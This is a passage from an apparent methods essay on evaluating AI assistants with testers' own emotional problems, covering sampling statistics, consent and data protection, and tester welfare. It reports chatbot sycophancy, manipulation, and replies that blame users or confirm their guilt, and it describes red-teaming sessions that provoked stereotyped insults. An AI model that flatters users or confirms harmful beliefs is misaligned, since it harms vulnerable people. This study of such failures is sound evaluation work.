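Organisers need a way to see which situations they have left out, and *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2025) is a good starting point. The researchers surveyed 283 people with experience of mental health difficulties who had all felt some negative psychological effect from using an AI chatbot. From 290 incidents, they identified 19 harmful AI behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 kinds of context, such as a person's medical history, finances or reason for using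 the chatbot.

Combining all of these gives 19 × 21 × 15 = 5,985 possibilities, far more than any panel of testers could cover. But an organiser can choose only the context. The assistant's behaviour and its effect on the tester are results. A practical grid could therefore have a row for each of the four main reasons that people in the survey gave for turning to a chatbot, and a column for each of the four groups into which Chandra and colleagues sort the AI behaviours:

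- Harmful or inappropriate content, such as a risky diet plan for someone with an eating disorder.
- Manipulation, which includes flattery as well as pressure. One chatbot suggested that noises a person had heard at home might be due to past schizophrenia.
- Breaches of trust, such as a poorly explained refusal to suggest ways of reducing anxiety.
- Poor delivery, such as relentless cheerfulness about a problem with a friend.

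The counts below are invented, and show how many of 30 testers met each kind of failure.

| Reason for using the assistant | Testers | Harmful content | Manipulation | Breach of trust | Poor delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 14 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Mental health advice | 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Information | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Companionship | 0 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

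Without the last row, a reader might assume that the assistant was safe as a companion, when nobody had tested it as one. The organiser could recruit more testers to fill the gap, but a diary study would probably be a better way to test companionship.

Testers within a row should also differ from one another. Chandra and colleagues combined survey answers into short stories. In two of them, an AI made a harmful suggestion to someone who was already upset. John, who was restless but coping, began to doubt the AI, while Leah, who was struggling with her body image, was physically harmed. An organiser who recruited only people like John would record the suggestion but underestimate how much harm it could do.

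The survey also has gaps. About 77% of the participants were aged 18 to 35, 97% spoke English as their main language, and 70% of the incidents involved ChatGPT as it was in 2024 or earlier. Only people who had noticed a bad effect qualified, so the survey would have missed those who were flattered by a chatbot and didn't mind. This gap could be large, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated sycophantic replies more highly than disapproving ones. Testers should therefore record the replies they liked as well as those they disliked, so that someone else can check both.

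### What 110 sessions from seven people can show

The number of sessions can make a test look more informative than it is. The seven Brown counsellors held 110 sessions, or 15.7 each on average. Two sessions by the same tester are likely to have more in common than two by different testers, because the tester brings the same family, writing style and dislikes to both. A second session therefore adds less information than a session by a new tester would.

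Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of sessions per tester, and ρ is the correlation between sessions by the same tester. At ρ = 0, these sessions are no more alike than sessions by different people, and at ρ = 1 they all give the same result. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for own-case sessions, so 0.3 is an assumption. It gives a design effect of 1 + 14.7 × 0.3 = 5.4. Dividing 110 by 5.4 gives about 20, so the 110 sessions give about as much information as 20 sessions by 20 different people.

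This matters most when a failure never appears. If a failure occurs in a proportion p of sessions, the chance that n independent sessions all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures, known as the 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper bound on the failure rate is 2.7% with 110 independent sessions and about 14% with 20. An organiser who ignored the overlap between sessions might report that a failure affects fewer than 3 conversations in 100, even though the evidence could not rule out 1 in 8. The table shows how much the bound changes with the assumed correlation.

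| Assumed correlation (ρ) | Design effect | Equivalent independent sessions | Upper bound if the failure never appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 110 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 45 | 6.5% |
| 0.3 | 5.4 | 20 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 8.4 | 13 | 20% |
| 1 | 15.7 | 7 | 35% |

If no session contains the failure, the correlation cannot be estimated because the outcomes do not vary, so the data do not show which row is right. The calculation also assumes that each counsellor held the same number of sessions. If one had held 50 and the other six had held 10 each, the 110 sessions would be equivalent to only about 12 independent ones.

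Asking the same people for more sessions hardly helps. If sessions with the same tester have a correlation of 0.3, seven testers can't provide more information than about 23 independent sessions, however many they hold. If 55 people held two sessions each, the same total of 110 would provide as much information as about 85 independent sessions, and the upper bound would fall to 3.5%.

Even these bounds are optimistic, because they apply only to users who resemble the testers and to failures the testers would notice. If testers recognised a particular failure only half the time, the 14% bound would roughly double. The Brown sessions also involved seven models and a prompt that kept changing, so they provide even less evidence about any one version.

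A single session can prove that a failure is possible with a given model and prompt, for example that a chatbot blames a tester for their own distress. An organiser who mainly wants to discover failures can therefore learn a lot from a few people who test for months, while one who wants to know how often a failure occurs should spend the budget on new testers.

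## Consent, privacy and research ethics review

The Brown researchers replayed old transcripts partly because, as they explain in *Therapy as an NLP Task*, a live experiment with an untested chatbot might harm vulnerable clients. They also mention a digital mental health company that drew criticism for using language models in its peer support service without explicitly telling users. Its founders had argued that informed-consent laws did not apply to that kind of test. Meanwhile, seven counsellors took their own problems to a chatbot 110 times.

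The counsellors had begun testing AI assistants with their own emotional problems without being asked to by the researchers. They knew they were talking to a machine, and their training helped them recognise a bad reply. A client who arrives upset and expects help has none of these advantages. But training doesn't make a problem less painful, and in one session the assistant blamed a counsellor, P7, for their own distress. In the ethics sections of their two papers, the researchers explain how they kept the counsellors' words confidential, but not what the counsellors had agreed to beforehand or how easily they could have declined.

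### Was it research on human subjects?

US universities send research on people to an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks whether the risks are acceptable and the consent is sound. Iftikhar and colleagues consulted Brown's board and describe their study as "research not involving human subjects". According to *Therapy as an NLP Task*, the board classed the study as programme evaluation. The board may have made two decisions, since the papers analyse the material differently. A study with either label does not need full review, but the labels are based on different parts of the law.

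The law is the Common Rule, a set of federal regulations. As Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, explain, it binds only institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow it. The key terms are in section 46.102, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes as *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020). Research is a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher does at least one of the following:

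- obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person, and uses, studies or analyses it
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information.

Programme evaluation usually falls outside the definition of research, because an organisation that checks its own service is not trying to learn something general. The counsellors' work fits this description well, since they were improving a prompt for their own platform. HHS says in its guidance on quality improvement that an intention to publish the results is not enough to make a project research.

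It describes the two papers less well. Iftikhar and colleagues present 15 violations as a framework for language models that act as counsellors, not as a list of faults in one platform's prompt. Under the University of Louisville's *Quality Improvement and Non-Human Research*, teams whose projects are not human subjects research should avoid presenting their results as applicable beyond the local setting. Louisville's rules don't bind Brown, but by that standard the papers look like research. Perhaps the counsellors were evaluating a programme and the researchers were doing research on the evaluation. The University of Illinois' *Quality Improvement/Quality Assurance* covers a similar case, in which someone expands a local project into a human subjects study and needs IRB review from that point.

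Iftikhar and colleagues give three reasons why their research had no human subjects: the data came from public sessions, identified no one, and concerned the chatbot's behaviour. The first reason applies only to the replayed transcripts, because the counsellors' own sessions are private. The third reason is much stronger. Kaushik and colleagues distinguish information *about* a person from information that comes *from* them. Someone paid to label sentences provides information about the sentences. In the same way, a counsellor who reports that the chatbot lectures too much provides information about the chatbot.

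But some of the counsellors' remarks were also about themselves. When P7 said that the chatbot had linked P7's actions to their "mental health issues", the researchers learned something about P7's health. *Therapy as an NLP Task* also describes an ethnography (a study of people through long observation) that aimed to understand how trained counsellors prompt and evaluate language models, which is partly a question about the counsellors. The classification is defensible for most of what the researchers analysed, but not obviously right for all of it.

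In other studies where testers use their own problems, it will often be clearer whether the tester is a human subject. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a crowdworker who does a job researchers could do themselves, such as labelling data, should have the same status as a researcher doing that job. They add that a researcher who labels data is not experimenting on herself. But she would be experimenting on herself if she discussed her own divorce with a chatbot and her colleagues measured her mood before and after. By the same reasoning, a tester who does this is a human subject. Measurements such as changes in mood and belief make a real problem worth using, but they also bring the study under the Common Rule.

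An organiser could avoid review by dividing the work. One team might hold the sessions and record the testers' moods, but analyse only the assistant's replies. It could then remove the names and give the mood data to a second team that never met the testers. Kaushik and colleagues call this a loophole, because a single study doing the same things would need review but the two separate studies might not. They recommend that regulators treat releasing such data like analysing it, and that review boards look at related studies together.

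Some research on human subjects is exempt from full review, including certain harmless interventions with adults who agree in advance. An institutional review board (IRB), rather than the researchers, has to certify the exemption, and it might doubt that spending an hour discussing one's divorce with an untested chatbot is harmless. Kim and colleagues obtained a board's approval before asking people to provoke insults about their own universities. A company outside the Common Rule may have no legal duty to get approval, but it can still ask an independent board to review its plans.

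### Employees who cannot easily refuse

A manager might tell a team of nine that the company needs volunteers to discuss a personal problem with its new assistant. If eight agree, the ninth has more or less revealed that they have something they would rather not discuss.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issues guidance on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) call it problematic for employers to rely on their staff's consent to use personal data, since employees may fear the consequences of refusing. The guidelines allow exceptions when refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In their example, a film crew is working in part of an office, and employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere until the filming ends.

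Everyone who signs up could choose between discussing their own problem with the assistant and playing a written character. The pay and credit would be the same, and the manager would not learn who chose which. The guidelines concern consent to the use of data, but this arrangement would also make it easier for testers to decline to discuss their own problem.

Pay can also put pressure on people who don't work for the organiser. The EDPB says in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) that making up for lost earnings would not normally affect whether consent is free, but a payment that forms a significant part of someone's regular income is more likely to. Four dollars for a single chat, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, seems unlikely to sway many people. A two-month testing contract might sway someone who would lose it by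 running out of problems they are willing to discuss. Public consultation on the draft closed on 25 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* (2026).

### Students and the counselling classroom

Standard 7.04 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code limits when psychologists may require students in a course or training programme to disclose their sexual history, abuse or neglect, psychological treatment, or relationships with parents, peers and partners. A programme may require this only if its admissions and programme materials clearly said so, or if it needs the information because a student's personal problems may be making their work incompetent or endangering someone. The standard does not stop a lecturer from inviting students to test a chatbot with their own problems. But most of the problems they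 brought would probably involve the listed topics, and students may feel obliged to accept an invitation from someone they depend on for grades and references.

Counselling students practise on one another, so their teachers have long faced the same choice between real and invented problems. Merrick (2006), in *Role-play and counselor education*, accepts that using real problems can help trainees understand themselves, but argues for invented clients in clinical training. One reason is that a teacher cannot forget what a student has disclosed. Merrick quotes other educators who think this knowledge can help a supervisor but can also "taint the evaluations" of the student in other classes and in faculty meetings. Promising that disclosures will not affect grades, as the American Counseling Association's code suggests, does not fully solve this. Students may also hold back because classmates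 will watch the recording, which leaves the practice session superficial.

Helen Garinger, who taught in six graduate programmes, reached a similar view from experience. She writes in Counseling Today that student clients either disclosed so much that they overwhelmed the student therapist or stayed so guarded that the therapist had little to work with. She now has students research and play a character over at least eight recorded sessions. Her evidence is her own observation and her students' favourable comments, which don't show that students learn more this way.

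The educators' solution suits training better than it suits tests that depend on real reactions. But their warning about teachers still applies, so nobody who grades, manages or hires a tester should read that tester's transcript.

### What to tell a tester beforehand

Pendse and colleagues note that OpenAI's account of its external red teaming lists informed consent among red teamers' needs. According to the EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), people must know at least who is responsible for their data, what kind of data it is, what it is for, and that they can withdraw consent. The purpose must be specific. The board gives "improving user experience" as an example that is too vague, and "improving our assistant" would probably fail for the same reason. Testers who use their own emotional problems need to know more than this minimum.

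The organiser should tell testers who will read the transcript, listing readers by role and including blind readers, contractors and translators. If a language model will score the conversation, the company that runs the model will also receive the text. Testers should also know whether any reader could recognise them, because a colleague may identify someone from a single sentence about their commute.

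The assistant's provider receives each message when the tester sends it, whatever the organiser does later. How long it keeps the text can depend on whether the tester uses a consumer app, a business account or an API. Staff may read conversations that a safety filter flags, which matters for a tester like P5, whose messages about abuse set off warnings. The organiser should check the terms for the exact account, save a dated copy and summarise the terms in a few sentences.

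The provider or the organiser might use the conversation to train a model. If a setting controls this, the organiser should turn training off before the session and show the tester that it is off. The tester should be able to take part in the evaluation without agreeing to training.

**What nobody can take back.** A promise that testers can withdraw at any time is misleading unless it says what withdrawal will achieve.

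| When the tester withdraws | What the organiser can still do | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| During the session | Stop and delete its own copy | The provider already has the messages sent so far |
| After readers have scored the transcript | Delete the transcript and leave out the scores | The readers may remember the story |
| After publication | Delete the transcript and stop using it | The published figures and quotations remain |
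| After public release of the transcript | Remove it from its own website | Other people may have downloaded it |
| After a model has trained on it | Leave it out of future training | The existing model may have learned from it |

Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If a tester agreed with one click, the organiser shouldn't make them write to the legal department to change their mind. The EDPB explains in its draft research guidelines that anything the organiser lawfully did with the data before the withdrawal remains lawful. After the withdrawal, the organiser must stop processing the data and delete or anonymise them, unless it has another legal basis for keeping them. The right to erasure also has an exception where deleting data would make a scientific study impossible or seriously impair it. An organiser that might use this exception should tell testers before the session.

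### When the conversation contains health data

The GDPR gives extra protection to some kinds of information, including health, religion and sexual orientation, whether the person states it or a reader can deduce it. The man who lost his father might write that his doctor has doubled his antidepressants, which is plainly health data. Even if he mentions no illness, a reader could infer that he is depressed if he says he has not slept properly or wanted to see anyone since March. An organiser should therefore assume that any own-case transcript may contain health data.

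The organiser needs one of the regulation's exceptions to use such data, and the most obvious is explicit consent. The tester has to make an express statement, for example in a signed form, an email or a recorded "yes". Starting the chat is not enough. Agreeing to take part in a study is different from agreeing to the use of one's data. The EDPB accepts a single form for both if it keeps the two requests clearly distinct, but says especially sensitive projects may need separate forms. National laws can add conditions.

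Explicit consent must also be freely given, which is hard to ensure when an employer wants staff to bring their own problems. To get around this, the employer can hire an outside organiser that tells the company what went wrong but never passes on transcripts or names. Alternatively, testers can keep their transcripts and report only the assistant's failures. Even those reports can reveal something about a tester's health, so the organiser should let testers check what it writes down.

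A company also cannot assume that the GDPR's special provisions for scientific research apply to its test. The EDPB's draft lists six signs of genuine research, including ethical standards, independence and results that others can check. A retailer that analyses its customers' purchases for marketing, without sharing the results, does not qualify. A private test meant only to improve a product would probably not qualify either, for similar reasons. The company could not then rely on the research exception to the right to erasure, or use "broad consent", which lets researchers ask people to agree to a field of research before planning each study.

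### The other people in the story

The man's story includes his aunt, with whom he quarrelled about the funeral music. She has not agreed to be included. He may describe her drinking, her debts or what she said at the graveside, and he will give only his own side.

The US definition of a human subject includes any living person about whom a researcher obtains identifiable private information, even if the two never meet. Neither this definition nor the GDPR covers a tester's dead father, but both cover a tester's aunt if a reader can identify her. Removing her name may not prevent that, because an organiser who knows the tester may easily find out who "my aunt" is. If an employee writes about "my manager", everyone in the office will know who that is.

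A tester who discusses his aunt with a chatbot cannot consent on her behalf, because consent under the GDPR concerns a person's own data. She has not made the information public either. In discussing social media, the EDPB distinguishes what people post about themselves from what a friend or relative posts about them. The GDPR also generally requires organisations to inform people whose data they obtained from somebody else, with exceptions where this would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair research. Writing to the aunt might cause a worse breach than the one it was meant to remedy, since she would learn that her nephew had discussed her with a chatbot.

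The best way to protect the people testers describe is to collect less information about them. Testers can change names, places and occupations before they type, so that the provider never receives the real ones. They should keep any detail that might affect the assistant's reply, such as the other person's gender, and note what they changed. Organisers can also exclude some stories, such as those about a colleague, a patient or a child whom readers could identify.

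Publishing transcripts increases the risk. In some of the conversations Iftikhar and colleagues reproduce, clients describe trouble with their parents. The clients agreed to publication and the transcripts contain no names, but neither paper mentions asking the parents. The released data also include the date, time and time zone of each message, so a relative who remembers that day might recognise the conversation. An organiser could reduce this risk by publishing the order of the messages instead of their timestamps.

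### Asking before and asking afterwards

*Therapy as an NLP Task* reports that the peer-support platform in the Brown study waited until a session had ended to ask the client for permission to publish it, and told clients that sharing was voluntary.

Asking for consent after the session has the advantage that people know what they would be sharing. The man might expect to talk about the funeral, but an hour later he may have described the year he and his father did not speak. If he had already agreed to publication, he would have to either avoid mentioning that year or remember to withdraw his consent.

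But permission given after a session cannot replace consent beforehand, because the provider already has the text and the tester has already risked a harmful reply. Someone who has just finished an upsetting conversation may also be too upset to decide well, or may agree out of gratitude. Asking a few days later would help. People who share their sessions may also differ from those who refuse. If clients were less willing to publish sessions that had gone badly or become very private, the 27 transcripts that the researchers replayed would make peer counselling look slightly better than it is.

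An own-case test therefore needs both. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) uses the term "dynamic consent" for asking participants for consent again as new uses of their data become known. It recommends this especially for long projects in which researchers stay in regular contact with participants.

### A consent sequence

The following sequence combines these requirements with some precautions that Kim and colleagues took. They warned people in the recruitment notice about offensive content, asked them to confirm their consent on the day, and promised full pay to anyone who stopped early.

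1. **Invitation.** The notice describes the test, the possible distress and the pay. People reply to someone who does not manage, grade or hire them. The organiser keeps no list of those who don't reply.
2. **Choice of problem.** Everyone who signs up can bring their own problem or play a written character. The pay, hours and credit are identical, and nobody has to give a reason.
3. **Consent to take part and to the use of data.** Testers receive the facts about readers, storage, training and withdrawal at least a day in advance, and answer the two requests separately. Anyone who wants to use their own problem but keep the transcript private can report only what the assistant did wrong. Anyone who does not want the provider to receive their story plays the character instead.
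4. **Confirmation on the day.** The organiser asks again before the first message. The tester can change the problem, switch to the character or go home, with full pay in each case.
5. **First look at the transcript.** After the session, the tester reads the transcript before anyone else does. They can remove passages, mark details about other people or delete the organiser's copy. The organiser has already paid them by this point.
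6. **Consent to share.** Several days later, the tester gives separate answers about blind readers, published quotations, public release and model training. Silence counts as a refusal.
7. **Last date for withdrawal.** The organiser reminds testers a week before it combines the results or publishes anything, and says what will no longer be possible afterwards. It confirms each deletion in writing.

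The organiser should publish how many people refused at each stage, provided the numbers don't identify anyone. If 30 people hold sessions about their own problems and only 12 let blinded readers see the transcripts, the readers' scores may mostly reflect the problems people minded sharing least.

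## Preventing and treating harm to testers

Even when a tester has understood and accepted every term of the consent form, the session can still hurt them. There are three main ways this can happen:

- Describing a problem can reopen it. The man who lost his father in March writes about the last week in hospital. The assistant replies kindly, but he lies awake until four.
- The assistant's reply can hurt. He writes that he never insisted on a doctor, and the assistant agrees that an earlier visit might have saved his father.
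- Repeating the exposure for work can wear a tester down. A contractor tells each new version of the assistant about her divorce. No single session upsets her much, but after two months she is thinking about her ex-husband more than before she took the job.

A precaution against one of these harms may not prevent the others. For example, a safer assistant would not have helped the man sleep, and limiting the number of sessions would not have softened the reply about the doctor.

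There is little direct evidence about testers. The people in the AI Security Institute's trial had only one conversation each, with a filtered model, so we can learn little from their brief dip in mood about the effects of hurtful replies or repeated sessions. Most of what follows comes from related kinds of work.

### When researchers ask about painful events

Researchers have studied reopening the most, because ethics boards worry that questions about trauma will cause extreme distress. The worry is reasonable. *The Burden of Research on Trauma for Respondents* notes that intense distress at a reminder is a key symptom of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and an interview question can be such a reminder. In *Participants' perspectives of weekly telephonic mood monitoring in South Africa*, one person who had answered two trauma questionnaires said that "all blocked memories came back"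 and called it shocking. Another also found that the conversation brought back the past, but thought it was a good conversation.

Studies of how people react to taking part in trauma research are, on average, reassuring. *Does it hurt to ask?* (2015) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of many such studies. One of the researchers told the University of Nebraska–Lincoln that answering questions about trauma does not seem to re-traumatise people. In *Participation in Trauma Research*, Griffin, Resick and colleagues studied 260 survivors of domestic violence, 108 of rape and 62 of physical assault, and found that the vast majority tolerated the assessments very well.

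People who tolerate a study may still find it distressing. *Developing Guidelines for Conducting Stigma Research With Transgender and Nonbinary Individuals* cites a meta-analysis in which about 25% of adults reported distress from taking part, with an interquartile range of 4.3% to 50%, though most people still considered it worthwhile. *The Reactions of Adolescents, Parents and Clinicians to Participating in Qualitative Research*, which concerns interviews about suicide and other traumatic deaths, found no contradiction between feeling distressed and finding the interview helpful. It suggests that distress can be a sign of engagement rather than harm.

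Two precautions in this research would be easy to copy. *Rethinking Sexual Trauma Research* suggests that clear warnings in the advertisements and information sheets may have kept distress low among university students who answered questions about sexual trauma. The warnings may also have put off people whom the questions would have upset, which would also be useful. In the study described in *Maltreatment history, trauma symptoms and research reactivity among adolescents*, researchers checked that participants knew they could stop by asking questions such as "Do you have to finish the experiment today?" Only 3 of 186 participants judged the experience negatively, but this does not show how much the questions helped.

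Trauma research is a less reliable guide to the effects of talking to an assistant, because researchers write their questions in advance, whereas nobody knows what an assistant will reply. *The LifeStories project* followed up people who had lived in Swiss infant care institutions as small children. The researchers arranged counselling for six of them (5%), in five cases after the person had read archived information about their own past. These are very few people, but they seem to have been upset more by what they read than by what they were asked to recall. An assistant can likewise tell a tester something about their own life that they had not considered and did not want to hear.

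### Red teamers and other content workers

Evidence about repeated exposure comes mainly from people who test or moderate content for a living. Pendse and colleagues list guilt, poor sleep, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of PTSD among red teamers. They also mention moral injury, the distress people feel when they have done or witnessed something that violates their values. They argue for better protection but present no new data. Their evidence for these symptoms comes mostly from a newspaper article by two people who had done such work and a study by Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), reported in *AURA*.

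Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or did red teaming, and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed did any red teaming, so the survey is weak evidence about red teamers. Among all respondents, nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale. Sleep quality averaged 3.46 out of 5, between fair and good, and tended to be worse among people who worked with content for longer without a break (r = 0.43). This is a reason to keep sessions short, although the correlation does not prove that long stretches worsen sleep.

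The interviews show how playing a malicious user can affect testers. One worker had to "dive into white supremacist blogs" to learn the language used there and bring it back to the team. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. Another red teamer liked working from a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring not to have invented them.

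A tester who asks for help with a bereavement does not have to think like a racist, so this kind of guilt should be less common when testers use their own problems. But these testers cannot work from a prepared list of prompts and have to write every message themselves. A tester who pushes the assistant to agree that he let his father die may feel ashamed of having written it.

Knowing that the other party is a machine only partly protects testers. Pendse and colleagues describe a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. They knew she was not real, yet their bodies showed signs of stress. The effect was weaker but still present when she communicated only by text.

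Not all red teamers suffer, since Pendse and colleagues note that those in an early Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. Gillespie and colleagues say there is little empirical research on the psychological effects of red teaming, so nobody yet knows how common lasting harm is.

### Leaving a part behind

Having testers play written characters instead of using their own problems carries its own risks. *The impact of simulation on people who act as simulated patients* reports on focus groups with 35 people who played patients for students at Maastricht. Most had felt some negative effects, but these were minor and short-lived and did not spoil their enjoyment of the work. The effects seemed to depend on how emotionally complex the role was, how many performances they gave in a row and how much time they had between performances.

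Some actors fare worse. Pendse and colleagues describe actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees and began to have similar symptoms in daily life. Others had their characters' nightmares or mistook a character's thoughts for their own. *Simulation Training in Psychiatry for Medical Education* reports that adolescents who played psychiatric patients identified more strongly with their roles.

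Clinical training may help protect testers. In *Developing Simulated and Virtual Patients in Psychological Assessment*, the researchers used clinical psychologists and psychotherapists instead of professional actors, because actors can find it hard to leave such roles. The clinicians could withdraw at any time. The researchers report no negative consequences from 294 simulations, but they did not compare the clinicians with actors.

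Performers use de-roling to separate themselves from a part after playing it. An actor might think of the character as a separate person, or move to another room and use physical movement to mark the boundary. For remote red teamers, Pendse and colleagues suggest using a different chat application, computer profile or alias for the work. They distinguish de-roling, which brings performers back to who they are, from debriefing, in which performers talk about how the role felt.

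De-roling should work well for the tester who plays a woman whose mother died three weeks ago. When the session ends, the tester can put away the character card, log out of the character's account and ring her own mother. The tester whose own father died can log out too, but he has no character to separate himself from, and reminding him who he is will also remind him that his father is dead.

The practice may still help with the parts of a session that he made up. If he told the assistant that he had killed his father, to see whether it would agree, he can say aloud afterwards that he wrote this as a test. He can also mark the end of his role as a tester, for example by closing his notes and leaving the desk. Journalists who handle traumatic images use similar rituals, such as imagining putting on a raincoat before they start. These steps don't resolve his grief, so he also needs someone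 to talk to about it.

Guidance for simulated patients suggests that roles are riskier when they overlap with the person's own life. The University of Alberta's *How to Self Debrief after an Intense Standardized Patient Role* advises people to avoid roles close to tough situations in their own past. In *Experiences of simulated patients in clinical skills laboratory*, simulated patients reported tiredness and agitation after difficult scenarios or ones that drew on personal experience. *Simulation Training in Psychiatry for Medical Education* warns that patients who act out their own mental illness could suffer psychological effects as serious as a mental health crisis, and that careless debriefing questions can hurt them. Testing an assistant with one's own problems deliberately creates this overlap, so it needs stronger safeguards than acting does.

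### Twenty people who provoked insults about themselves

Of the studies that measured testers' distress, the one by Kim and colleagues is the closest to a session in which testers bring their own emotional problems. Kim and colleagues asked students and graduates of South Korean regional universities to provoke the assistant into insulting people like themselves. These testers wanted the assistant to fail, so they probably received far more hurtful replies than people asking for help would.

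Of the 117 people who expressed interest, the researchers selected 20 who had experienced discomfort over the stereotype. They used a questionnaire about trauma symptoms to exclude seven applicants who showed signs of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness, and gave them information about counselling. Each session took place by video call and lasted two to two and a half hours:

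1. The researchers spent 20 minutes explaining AI bias and red teaming.
2. Participants answered questions about their mood, distress and self-esteem.
3. They spent 45 minutes trying to make an assistant of their choice produce stereotypes.
4. They answered the same questions again.
5. They had a break of at least five minutes, with a breathing meditation that they could decline.
6. The researchers interviewed them for 30 to 60 minutes and debriefed them.

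Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful. The table shows how their answers changed. Cohen's d is the size of the average change relative to how much the changes varied between people. A value of 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Change after 45 minutes | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of being stereotyped | Rose | 0.71 |
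| Regard for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | – |

The increases in distress and negative emotions were large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in participants' regard for their own group only just reached significance (p = 0.049), so that finding needs to be replicated. A study of 20 people could easily miss a small fall in personal self-esteem, so the results don't rule one out.

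Five participants' reactions led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and had begun to accept the insults. Others felt that their future might not turn out well, or felt drained and ashamed. One participant took the replies as a summary of what people secretly think, saying "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". A bereaved tester could make the same mistake. If an assistant tells him that his father might have lived, he may believe that other people think so too but were too polite to tell him.

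Testers reacted differently when they could not get the assistant to insult them. One participant, whose attempts all failed, felt ashamed of having drawn on their own experiences to try to make the assistant call them inferior. Others found its refusals comforting.

Most participants nevertheless looked back on the session positively and were willing to take part again. Some were proud of exposing the bias or glad to talk about discrimination they rarely discussed. Many said they had learned to be more critical of AI, and some hoped their work would protect other people. Kim and colleagues think this sense of purpose may have protected participants' self-esteem. The interviews give that idea some support, but participants were speaking to the researchers who had just run the session and may have been polite.

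The researchers screened participants, warned them about offensive content and promised full pay to anyone who stopped early. They also limited the task to one 45-minute block and had a counselling psychologist watch for distress. Participants received contact details for free counselling for a week afterwards, and none reported lasting distress.

Distress rose considerably despite these precautions. It might have risen more without them, but the study had no comparison group and did not test any safeguard separately. Participants answered the second set of questions before the meditation and debriefing, so nobody knows whether these helped. The study also had no long-term follow-up. Gillespie and colleagues point out that testers at a red-teaming event may have needed the on-call therapists even though nobody used them.

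Kim and colleagues now recommend counting safe replies as achievements too, because their participants could succeed only by being insulted. The same applies when testers use their own problems. If an organiser praises or pays testers for the failures they find, a man who gets a kind reply about his father has a reason to keep pushing until he gets an unkind one.

### Trainees who told classmates about real problems

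*Peer counselling versus role-playing* (Ruiz Rodríguez, Bados López and colleagues, 2018), a study at the University of Barcelona that did not involve AI, compared real problems with invented ones. In it, 202 master's students in clinical and health psychology practised listening and empathy on one another. The student in the client role described a real personal problem in peer counselling and acted a client from instructions in role-play. Students worked in groups of three or four, took turns as client, therapist and observer, and then discussed the exercise with the whole class.

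At the end of the course, they rated how useful each method had been, out of 10.

| What the method helped with | Real problem | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness, in general | 7.99 | 7.15 |
| Professional skills, in general | 8.70 | 8.46 |
| Self-awareness, through active listening | 7.50 | 7.04 |
| Professional growth, through active listening | 8.69 | 8.47 |
| Self-awareness, through empathy | 8.05 | 7.43 |
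| Professional growth, through empathy | 8.41 | 8.83 |

Students preferred real problems for everything except professional growth in empathy, and most of the differences were small. The exception may be due more to the subject than the method. In the empathy role-play, a student played a young woman revealing that she had been raped at 15, while the students with real problems talked about a difficulty with someone important to them. These results are the students' own opinions, and nobody independently measured whether they became better therapists.

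The results on discomfort are more relevant to testers. Before the course, students expected their discomfort at sharing personal experiences to average 5.74 out of 10, but afterwards they rated it 4.77 on average. Before the course, 42% expected a score of 7 or more, and 26% said afterwards that they had felt uncomfortable. The average fell by less than half a standard deviation (the standard deviations were 2.1 and 2.3), though Ruiz Rodríguez and colleagues call the fall large.

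The study also compared what students expected with what they remembered. The first question was about people the students did not know well, and by the end of the course they knew those people much better. Nobody measured discomfort during or immediately after an exercise, so the study shows that sharing was less awkward than students had feared, but not that it became less awkward with practice.

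The students also had support that a tester working alone lacks. The teachers began with less emotional subjects, kept the groups small and let the students choose their roles in the first exercises, and both teachers and classmates were present throughout. Discussing a personal problem is probably more embarrassing in front of others, so someone testing with their own problem may prefer to be alone. But classmates can notice when someone goes quiet and ask whether they are all right, while a tester alone at home has only the assistant to notice.

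### Therapists who practise on themselves

Some training programmes ask therapists to use on themselves the techniques they will teach clients. One of them, PRACTICE What You Preach, supplements training in cognitive behavioural therapy for trauma. *TF-CBT Training Augmented with a Self-Care Focus* describes how therapists practise skills such as relaxation and questioning their own unhelpful thoughts, then share their experiences with the group. The aim is partly to prevent secondary traumatic stress, the symptoms people can develop from working with other people's trauma.

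*Disseminating Trauma-Focused Cognitive Behavioral Therapy with a Systematic Self-care Approach* describes a training programme in which therapists work on themselves, which is intended to protect them. This makes it seem less reckless for testers to use their own emotional problems, but the therapists get far more support. Their training takes eight or nine months and includes four and a half days in person and 18 calls with an expert. They also practise established techniques, whereas a tester tries whatever the assistant suggests.

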